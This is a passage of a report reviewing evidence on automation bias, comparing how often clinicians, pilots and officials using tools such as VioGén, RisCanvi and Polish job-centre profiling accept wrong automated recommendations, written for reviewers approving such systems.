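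The 14.4% of right answers that dermatologists gave up counts only negative consultations, so their wrong-advice acceptance rate must be higher.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, only 7% of all AI-assisted assessments were negative consultations, but this figure understates how much the AI influenced the experts. Their final estimates of tumour-cell percentages lay, on average, about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's. If an expert first estimates 60%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 50%, the change isn't counted because both of the expert's estimates are above the 25% threshold.

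Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. There were 19 negative consultations in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But the experts relied more on the AI with the countdown, and their estimates in the negative consultations were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle much. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the backlog of work.

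Medication alerts are a familiar example of clinicians ignoring automated advice. Prescribing software warns about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors routinely override most of the warnings. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor already knows about the risk or it doesn't matter for that patient. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are exercising judgement or dismissing the warnings without considering them.

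A low acceptance rate for wrong recommendations can be misleading. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a widely used sepsis model whose alerts were false about 88% of the time. A doctor who dismissed nine in ten of all alerts at random would accept only 10% of the false ones, but would also ignore about 11 of the 12 real cases in every hundred alerts.

### Trials in which AI advice helped

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises large trials of detection tasks, which provide the best evidence that AI advice helps clinicians. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors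 found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths and in 40.4% without it.

These results are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues. A screening trial measures outcomes over all patients, most of whom get correct advice, while Dratsch and colleagues focused on wrong advice. Radiologists could accept most of an AI's errors and still find more cancers with it if the errors are rare enough. A gate reviewer needs the trial to judge whether the system is worth having and the experiment to judge how much protection the human check adds.

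Doctors can also revise their decisions for the better when the task involves more than detection. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions, received help from GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw the man and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw the woman. Much of the gain came from the triage question. The right answer was to send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% chose this at first, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days.

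When the researchers gave the same case to a later version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the doctors' most common mistake. The doctors' willingness to accept advice was useful because the advice happened to be right, and a software update could have made it wrong.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, found even larger gains. Four radiologists classified deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. With the stronger of two language models, the two junior radiologists' agreement with an expert panel rose from 61.75% to 87.75%, and the two senior radiologists' rose from 77% to 92.25%. The model alone scored 87.4% on the full set of reports, while the radiologists classified only a sample of them. The juniors would have scored about the same by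 copying the model. The seniors scored higher, so they probably caught some of its errors.

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through difficult written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why, but the doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression.

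### Why the rates differ

Anyone who picks a single number from this literature should first check what it is a share of.

| Study | Response to wrong advice | Counted out of | First judgement recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 54.5% to 80.2% answered wrongly | All wrong suggestions | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50% accepted | All wrong recommendations | No |
| Festor and colleagues | 17% not stopped | All unsafe recommendations | Yes |
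| Küper and colleagues | 14.4% abandoned a right answer | Wrong advice after a right first answer | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% abandoned a right answer | All assisted assessments | Yes |

The three lowest figures come from studies that recorded the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's recommendation. These figures are lower partly because Küper and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues don't count cases where the clinician's first answer already had the same error as the AI's. People may also defend an answer more firmly once they have committed to it.

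That can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the chest-pain trial also gave their own answers first and then changed many of them. The dermatologists in an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, did the same. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 46% of cases, compared with 10% in the study by Küper and colleagues. Both groups were dermatologists judging skin lesions, so the rate can vary widely even within the same specialty and type of task.

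How hard the advice is to check probably matters a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because the system points to a spot and the doctor can look at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis, but it fits the results here fairly well. An absurd dose is easy to reject, while a BI-RADS category that is slightly off is hard to reject without grading the whole image again. A missing prompt is harder still to catch, because without a marked spot the reader has to search the entire image as if the AI weren't there.

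Choudhury and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis. Participants' trust was a weaker indicator of whether the advice was right in cases they found difficult. This is a problem for human checks in general, because difficult cases are where a hospital would most want the clinician to catch an error.

Experience helps clinicians reject wrong recommendations, but not reliably. It made a large difference among the mammogram and aneurysm readers. In the intensive-care simulation, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the senior doctors, but this protects patients only if someone senior is available to give one.

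In the studies by Küper and colleagues and by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced clinicians relied less on the AI overall, so they may also have rejected more good advice. A gate reviewer therefore can't assume that assigning senior staff to a model will lower the final error rate. That depends on how often they accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, and in most of these studies only one of those rates is clear.

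Finally, the planted errors were very common. The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms that followed the practice set, in half of the flawed group's cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and in 52% of the nurses' cases. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often. People who see so many errors will probably grow suspicious, and if so, experiments would understate how readily clinicians accept the rare errors of a good model.

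The evidence for that is mixed. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right, and trust declined over time in one set of cases but not in the other. In the final stage of the heart-sound trial described earlier, the system was wrong every time, and participants still followed it on 42% of recordings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students used an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Their trust had fallen by the end, but the AI's feedback still did not help them when it was wrong. That AI had performed well on its developers' test images but badly on images from a real hospital, a kind of failure that pre-deployment review is meant to find.

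### From reading tasks to daily practice

Laboratory reading tasks show that advice can lead trained clinicians into errors when they believe it comes from an AI. The tasks are good evidence of this because the researchers control the advice and know the right answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens on a ward. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues knew that no patient depended on their answers, and they had no patient history that could have led them to reject a bad suggestion.

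This could distort the results in either direction. People may take less care when nothing is at stake, or more care because researchers are watching. An experiment also lasts an hour or so, while a radiologist may use the same system for years. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI routinely. In the colonoscopies they did without it, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% over the following three months. Other changes in those months could explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, clinicians might become worse at catching a model's errors the longer they work with it, and no test before release would detect that.

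Evidence from real clinics is scarce and mixed. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

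Clinicians also defer to advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors who now trust a model too much may therefore have trusted the colleague it replaced too much as well. The fair comparison is between how often the model is wrong and how often the colleague was.

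Gate reviewers can best use the published rates by checking whether an approval would hold across their range. In the triage example, the model gets 500 of 10,000 levels wrong. If nurses accepted wrong levels as rarely as the intensive-care doctors accepted unsafe doses, 85 of those errors would pass. At the rate in the nurse-dominant study, 250 would pass, and at the upper limit for inexperienced mammogram readers, about 400 would. If the model is acceptable only at the low end of that range, then before approving it the gate reviewers need to measure how often the hospital's own nurses accept wrong levels.

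## How often pilots and crews accept wrong recommendations

In simulator experiments from the 1990s, pilots did not reliably catch wrong recommendations, even when the correct information was in plain view. A pilot who doubts a warning can often check it by looking at a gauge, which is much easier than grading a mammogram again.

The automation in these experiments followed fixed rules or a script the researchers had written, so none of it had learned from data. The results from students are more detailed than those from professional pilots.

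### Students with an aid that was sometimes wrong

In the simulated flying task described earlier, Skitka gave half of 80 students an automated aid. Each student sat alone at a screen divided into four parts. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The second showed a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue triangles, and the student pressed a matching button at each one. The third showed gauges, and when one entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the right button before it returned to normal. In the fourth, the aid announced each event and recommended a response.

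The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but told them that the gauges and map were always right. The eight flights of just over eight minutes included 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
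| 6 events with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid saw no prompts, and their "about 6" is their total minus the other two rows. On the six events with no prompt, any button press counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed something.

Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six.

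These results fit the formula for final errors. The aid was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and the students went along with 53% of those failures. They also made errors on 5.6% of the events the aid got right. Overall, students using the aid got 11.3% of events wrong, compared with 12% if they had copied it every time and 16.3% for students without it. They therefore met both standards proposed by Schlicker and colleagues, but barely beat the aid alone. With the same 53% and 5.6% rates, students using the aid would make more errors than the aid alone if it failed on fewer than about 11% of events.

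The students generally trusted the aid too little, estimating on average that it reported 81% of events when it actually reported 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Similarly, the nurses rated wrong recommendations lower but accepted half of them. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they were asked about this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

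### The false engine fire

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

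Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. "Virtually all" is too vague to use as a rate, and one dramatic event may not represent how pilots treat routine advice, but it is hard to blame the result on inexperience.

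When they had time to think, the pilots themselves judged that shutting down the engine was not the better choice, and checking another indicator takes seconds. Shutting it down might be better if there were no time to check, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while a crew that shuts down a healthy engine can usually still land.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot could therefore sincerely say that the other indicators had confirmed the fire. This matters to gate reviewers who interview staff after a trial run, because a nurse who reports checking the blood pressure before confirming level 4 may be describing what nurses normally do. A log of which screens the nurse opened is better evidence, though it can't show what the nurse took in.

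Skitka used a written scenario to test whether people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at contrary evidence or because they discount it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as the researchers varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

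On average, the students showed no preference for the computer, though some consistently leaned towards it and others towards the gauges. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had probably followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges. That is plausible, but these students saw each source's reliability as a percentage and had no joystick to handle. A pilot in flight has to judge reliability from memory.

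### An electronic checklist that completed itself

Pilots use checklists partly to make sure they check the aircraft's actual condition before they act. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them without acknowledgement. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four flights in a NASA simulator.

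*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported how crews handled an engine shutdown in what appears to be the same simulation. In Skitka's account, the automated monitoring showed severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist.

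These percentages may rest on very few crews. If the twelve crews were divided evenly among the three checklists, the comparison is between three of four crews and one of four. Even if the checklist made no difference, four shutdowns among eight crews would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The result is in the same direction as those of the other experiments, but 75% is not a reliable estimate of how often crews follow a faulty system.

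The 1992 experiment also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that memorised steps discourage crews from gathering information, as do checklists that encourage reliance on the displayed status. Automation bias may therefore share a cause with ordinary habit. If so, a nurse who has confirmed a thousand correct levels may confirm the next one out of habit, even without particularly trusting the model.

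### Whether a second crew member catches more

Airliners normally carry two pilots, and a hospital might hope that a second nurse would give similar protection. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. As before, the aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions.

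Across pairs and individuals, the average was 1.85 missed events and 3.25 wrong instructions followed. Skitka found no significant difference between the two on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) likewise reported that crews were as likely to err as people working alone.

If the two members of a pair had missed errors independently, and either could have prevented the mistake, the same overall averages would imply that individuals followed about 3.9 wrong instructions and pairs about 2.6, with a similar gap for missed events. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large. It could easily have missed an improvement of half an event, so the second person may have helped a little. But even that improvement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.65 between the two people's misses, slightly above the 0.6 at which the hospital's second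 nurse added little.

The co-pilot had little chance to help because both students saw the same wrong instruction at the same moment, and the co-pilot could stop the pilot only by speaking up before the pilot pressed the button. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen. A second nurse who judged the patient without seeing the model's level or the first nurse's decision might do better, but the experiment with co-pilots did not test that.

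According to Skitka, automation bias persisted in a parallel NASA study of professional crews. But that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals.

Two pilots using a checklist can still miss a problem. Dismukes (2007) discusses five accidents in which highly experienced pilots forgot a simple step that they had performed correctly thousands of times before. Each time, the other pilot did not notice and the checklist did not reveal the omission. These were memory lapses and involved no wrong recommendations. Accident records also leave out lapses that a second pilot caught, which may be far more common.

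Rank may matter as well. The thesis *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* examined serious events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020 and found that in most of them the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. Earlier research found the same pattern in the 1990s. Because pilots commonly take turns flying, the imbalance may mean that junior pilots find it harder to challenge a captain than the reverse. But captains may also keep the most difficult flights for themselves, which would produce the same pattern. The finding is still a reason for hospitals to test a second check with staff of the ranks that will perform it, especially if a junior nurse will confirm a senior nurse's decisions.

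### Correct warnings that pilots do not follow

Pilots also reject correct automated recommendations. In July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

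The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of the collision-avoidance system, and the rules at the time were unclear about which took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when the two conflict. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions, so a crew that disobeys can undo the other crew's correct response. Pilots also have only seconds to react and often can't see the other aircraft well enough to judge its path. Asking them to verify the system's advice first would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

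Crews have also dismissed correct ground-proximity warnings. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Investigators found that the captain had switched off the terrain warning system after it sounded because he assumed its terrain database was faulty. Two accidents can't show how often pilots ignore correct warnings, but they show that a low acceptance rate doesn't prove safety, since pilots may be rejecting correct warnings too.

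False alarms probably explain part of this behaviour. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that designers of an alerting system choose a threshold that balances missed events against false alerts. When real danger is rare, even a good system can raise mostly false alerts. For example, if one situation in a thousand is dangerous, a system that detects 99% of dangerous situations and sounds in 1% of safe ones would give about ten false alerts for every real one.

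In simulations of uncrewed aircraft, Dixon and Wickens (2003–2006) found that people adapted to the most common mistake of an automated aid. When it gave many false alarms, they began to ignore alarms and missed real failures. When it mostly missed failures, they watched the raw instrument readings more closely but neglected their other tasks. They also responded faster to its alarms, apparently without verifying them.

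Lees and Lee (2007) found that false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but that alarms people saw as unnecessary increased both. An alarm can be unnecessary if it responds to something real that the person considers harmless. A sepsis alert for a patient whose fast pulse has a known, harmless cause might therefore damage nurses' trust less than one for a patient who looks entirely well. The experiment did not include nurses, so this is a guess, but a hospital could check it during a trial run.

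The order in which a model makes its mistakes may also matter to gate reviewers. If a triage model raises many false sepsis alerts in its first months, nurses may be ignoring it by the time a real case arrives. A short test with nurses who are new to the model would not reveal this.

### From fixed rules to learned models

The aviation results apply best when a nurse, like a pilot, has other work competing for attention and contrary evidence close at hand. Even then, the situations differ because the students knew for certain that their gauges were right, while a nurse's readings can be wrong. If a pulse oximeter overstates a patient's blood oxygen, the model and the nurse both rely on the same wrong number, and looking at the reading again won't reveal the error.

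Fixed rules also make it easier to prepare people for a system's failures. An engineer can often work out which broken sensor would produce a false fire warning, describe the case in a manual and have crews practice it in a simulator. A learned model can be wrong about a patient who looks ordinary to the nurse, and its developers may be unable to predict which patients it will get wrong. Its errors are therefore probably harder to catch than those in the cockpit experiments, although none of those experiments compared the two kinds of system.

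The experiments are also decades old, and today's pilots have trained with automation from the start. They may know its weaknesses better or check it less, and the old error rates don't show which.

The false engine fire showed that displaying the correct information on the panel does not ensure that a crew will act on it. An approval that relies on a crew to recognise and correct a fault, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX did, therefore needs evidence from people like those who will use the system, working under a realistic workload.

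## How often public officials follow automated scores

Public bodies hold some of the largest records of people accepting or changing automated recommendations, but those records rarely show which recommendations were wrong. Unlike a pilot, who can check a fire warning against a gauge, a caseworker has no instrument for checking which jobseekers will struggle to find work, and a police officer has none for checking which man will attack his partner again.

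Three European systems come up often in this debate. One sorted unemployed people in Poland, one rates the danger to women who report domestic violence in Spain, and one rates prisoners in Catalonia.

| System | Who could change the result | What a change required | Share changed | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre profiles | The caseworker | A written reason, which the software logged | 0.58% | A 2015 ministry document |
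| VioGén (Spanish police) | The police officer | The change had to be an increase | About 5% | A 2014 study, and officials in 2024 |
| RisCanvi (Catalan prisons) | About 100 staff called validators | No condition reported | 5% or less | One official's estimate |

All three tools use fixed scoring formulas. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) concludes that neither Spanish tool strictly meets the EU AI Act's definition of AI. The officials who use these tools still review cases.

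### Profiles in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question form to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. The software added up the points and proposed a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. People in the third profile, roughly a third of the total, could get almost no help.

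Caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles, or about 1 in 170, according to a labour ministry figure cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the system, puts the share at just under 1 in 100, and later research reports only that it was below 4%. The ministry's figure dates from the system's first year or so, when job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals.

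To disagree with the system, a caseworker had to type a justification and saw a warning in green that every change was recorded so the ministry could check it later. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker of this kind, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

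The staff did not trust the system much, so the 0.58% figure is not a sign of blind trust. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also report that 49.3% of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once, so many were evidently willing to disagree with the system, though they rarely did.

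Caseworkers could also influence the profile without overriding it, because they chose which answers to enter. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. One caseworker ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Caseworkers also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score would have been. If they did this through the answers, the log would record it as agreement with the software, and the 0.58% would not include it.

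Nobody knew which profiles were wrong, and there was probably no right answer. The ministry adjusted the points and cut-offs until the formula put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of all unemployed people. Many of them would have moved to a different profile although nothing in their lives had changed. The ministry had chosen the wrong target, which is the fourth kind of failure in the list for gate reviewers, and caseworkers cannot correct it by changing individual profiles.

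The people being profiled could not easily point out mistakes, because they did not see which answers the caseworker ticked and could not appeal. Some did not know they had a profile. Poland's audit office criticised the system as ineffective and potentially discriminatory. A 2018 Constitutional Tribunal ruling led the government to abolish it, but the ruling concerned the legal basis for using the data, not how often the profiles were wrong.

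### Police risk scores in Spain

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer fills in a form about the attack, the man and her situation. VioGén converts the answers into a risk level, which determines the minimum protection the police must give her. This protection may be little more than follow-up calls at the lowest levels, and is a round-the-clock guard at the highest.

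Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that Spanish police officers could raise the automatic risk level but not lower it, and that they kept it unchanged in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure a decade later for a New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may not have changed in that time, or people may have kept repeating an old statistic.

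The system has changed since 2014. The police began using a new version of the form in 2019, and Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set up a new protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, from June 2025. Ministerio del Interior's *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) now shows four risk levels, the lowest of which is "low". The old form had a level below that, which English-language reports translate as "negligible" or "unappreciated". A gate reviewer should treat 95% as a historical figure for a tool that the police have since replaced.

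The 95% figure is a share of cases, although Eticas at one point writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. The two shares can differ widely, as in Poland, where about half the caseworkers had made at least one change but fewer than 1% of profiles were changed.

The ban on lowering levels makes the 95% hard to interpret, because an officer who thinks the level is too high leaves the same record as one who agrees with it. The ban is defensible, since protecting a woman who turns out to be safe does much less harm than failing to protect one who is in danger. But if VioGén overstates the risk, the ban prevents the officer from correcting it, even if the officer has no automation bias.

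Raising a level also commits the police to more work. The Star quotes a police union saying that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and a commander in Seville saying that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload. An officer who doesn't believe a "low" level might still accept it because the station has nobody available to send.

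Some outcome data are available for VioGén, but not for the Polish system. According to interior ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Reporters also looked at judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk.

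That figure should be compared with the share of all women who receive those ratings, which was 83% of active cases in 2024. The deaths date from earlier years, but if the share was similar then, women with low ratings were less likely to be killed than women with higher ones, so the score contains some information. Even so, more than half of the women killed had ratings that entitled them to the least protection. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

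A rating may have been correct when the officer accepted it even if the woman was later attacked. If 14 in 100 women with a certain set of answers suffer further harm, a rating can describe the group correctly and still be disastrous for those 14. Conversely, when the police guard a woman rated at extreme risk and she is not attacked, nobody can tell from the record whether the rating was too high or the guard prevented an attack.

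AlgorithmWatch describes a 2017 study in which VioGén's developers measured how well it ranks cases. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who suffers further harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. The result was between 0.658 and 0.8, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0.658, the score puts about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. An officer could catch many of these errors if the interview or the police records contain information the score lacks.

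In January 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid at low risk after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and the police accepted the rating. He killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told reporters that the police had not interviewed them, and a police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The score depended on her answers, and the officer who accepted it had no others. This is a single case, so it does not show how often this happens.

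Judges are supposed to provide a further check on VioGén, but they see the same rating. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. A second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers rely on the same recommendation, as with the two triage nurses.

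### Prison risk ratings in Catalonia

RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or break the conditions of temporary leave. Staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings into the software, which rates the risk as low, medium or high. The rating informs decisions on temporary leave, transfers and parole, but justice officials make the final decision. A later audit by Eticas estimated that RisCanvi had directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022 (Euronews, 2024).

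*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that about 750 people worked with the tool every day. Around 100 of them were validators, who decided whether the rating fitted the information their colleagues had entered. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the rating "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is the weakest of the three figures because it is one official's estimate and he gave no records to support it.

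RisCanvi's accuracy is better documented. An official report from 2014 gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, meaning that 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend had a medium or high rating, and 57% of those who did not reoffend had a low rating. AlgorithmWatch explains the sensitivity figure the wrong way round. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend.

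Together, these figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, RisCanvi would give a low rating to about 25 who reoffended and a medium or high rating to about 383 who did not, making 408 wrong ratings. If validators changed 50 ratings, they would correct at most 50 errors and accept at least 358 wrong ratings, so the wrong-advice acceptance rate would be at least 88%.

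The Catalan government gives a more favourable account of its tool, telling the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's level of success is between 75% and 80% (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*). If "success" means the share of ratings that prove right, officials would still leave at least three-quarters of the wrong ones unchanged.

By the same reasoning, if people change a share d of any system's results and the model is wrong in a share e, the wrong-advice acceptance rate is at least 1 − d/e. If 10% of the Polish profiles had been wrong by some agreed standard, at least 94% of the wrong ones would have gone through without being openly changed. The rule is useless when changes are more common than errors. Officers changed 5% of VioGén's results, so if the model was wrong in 3% of cases, they might have corrected every error or none.

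### Why a low override rate does not measure automation bias

Evidence of automation bias would have to show that validators kept ratings that the file itself contradicted, and no published record shows this. Even if validators accepted 88% of wrong ratings, that would not be enough, because the evidence at the time of a prison interview may justify a high rating for someone who then never reoffends. Nobody could have recognised most of those 383 ratings as mistakes by reading the file.

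Officials may also keep a result they think is wrong. The Polish caseworkers had to justify changes in writing and had an interview every few minutes, and the Spanish officers were not allowed to lower a level. Telling these officials about automation bias would achieve little. *How Context Matters*, a study of frontline oversight in the Polish job centres, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the setting they work in. It groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

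The two explanations call for different remedies. If caseworkers believe a bad profile, they may need better evidence about the person in front of them. If they disbelieve it but dread the paperwork, the job centre needs to make it easier to disagree. Either could produce an override rate of 0.58%. A gate reviewer given such a figure could ask a sample of staff to judge old cases without the score, then compare their answers with what they originally accepted.

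Caseworkers can also ignore a statistical tool. In the 2000s, Swiss employment offices tested software that predicted which training or job programme would suit each client best. Half the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, received its predictions but kept full discretion over the choice of programme. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports that these caseworkers largely ignored the software's suggestions.

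The Swiss and Polish caseworkers did broadly similar jobs but responded to their tools in nearly opposite ways. Swiss caseworkers lost nothing by disagreeing with theirs, which fits the idea that the consequences of disagreeing strongly affect whether officials follow a tool. The comparison doesn't prove this by itself, because the tools and countries also differed.

### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

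Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test by accident. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have used a tool that estimates from county records the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home, and shows it as a score from 1 to 20. After the launch, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so staff saw scores for some families that were higher or lower than the model should have produced.

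*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to staff with the correct scores and with the staff's decisions. The tool's launch changed those decisions, so staff were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This result answers the question that the European records leave open, because the researchers knew which scores were wrong. The staff also didn't know they were being tested, and the families were real, so it is probably the best evidence that public officials can catch a tool's errors in ordinary work.

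The staff had a good chance of catching these errors. They heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could look up a family's history themselves. If the score was low because the software had miscounted earlier reports, staff could still read those reports. Reading the records would not reveal the error in a model that had correct inputs but had learned a misleading pattern. A score also counts as "wrong" here only if it differed from what the model should have displayed, and even the correct score was a prediction that could be wrong about the child.

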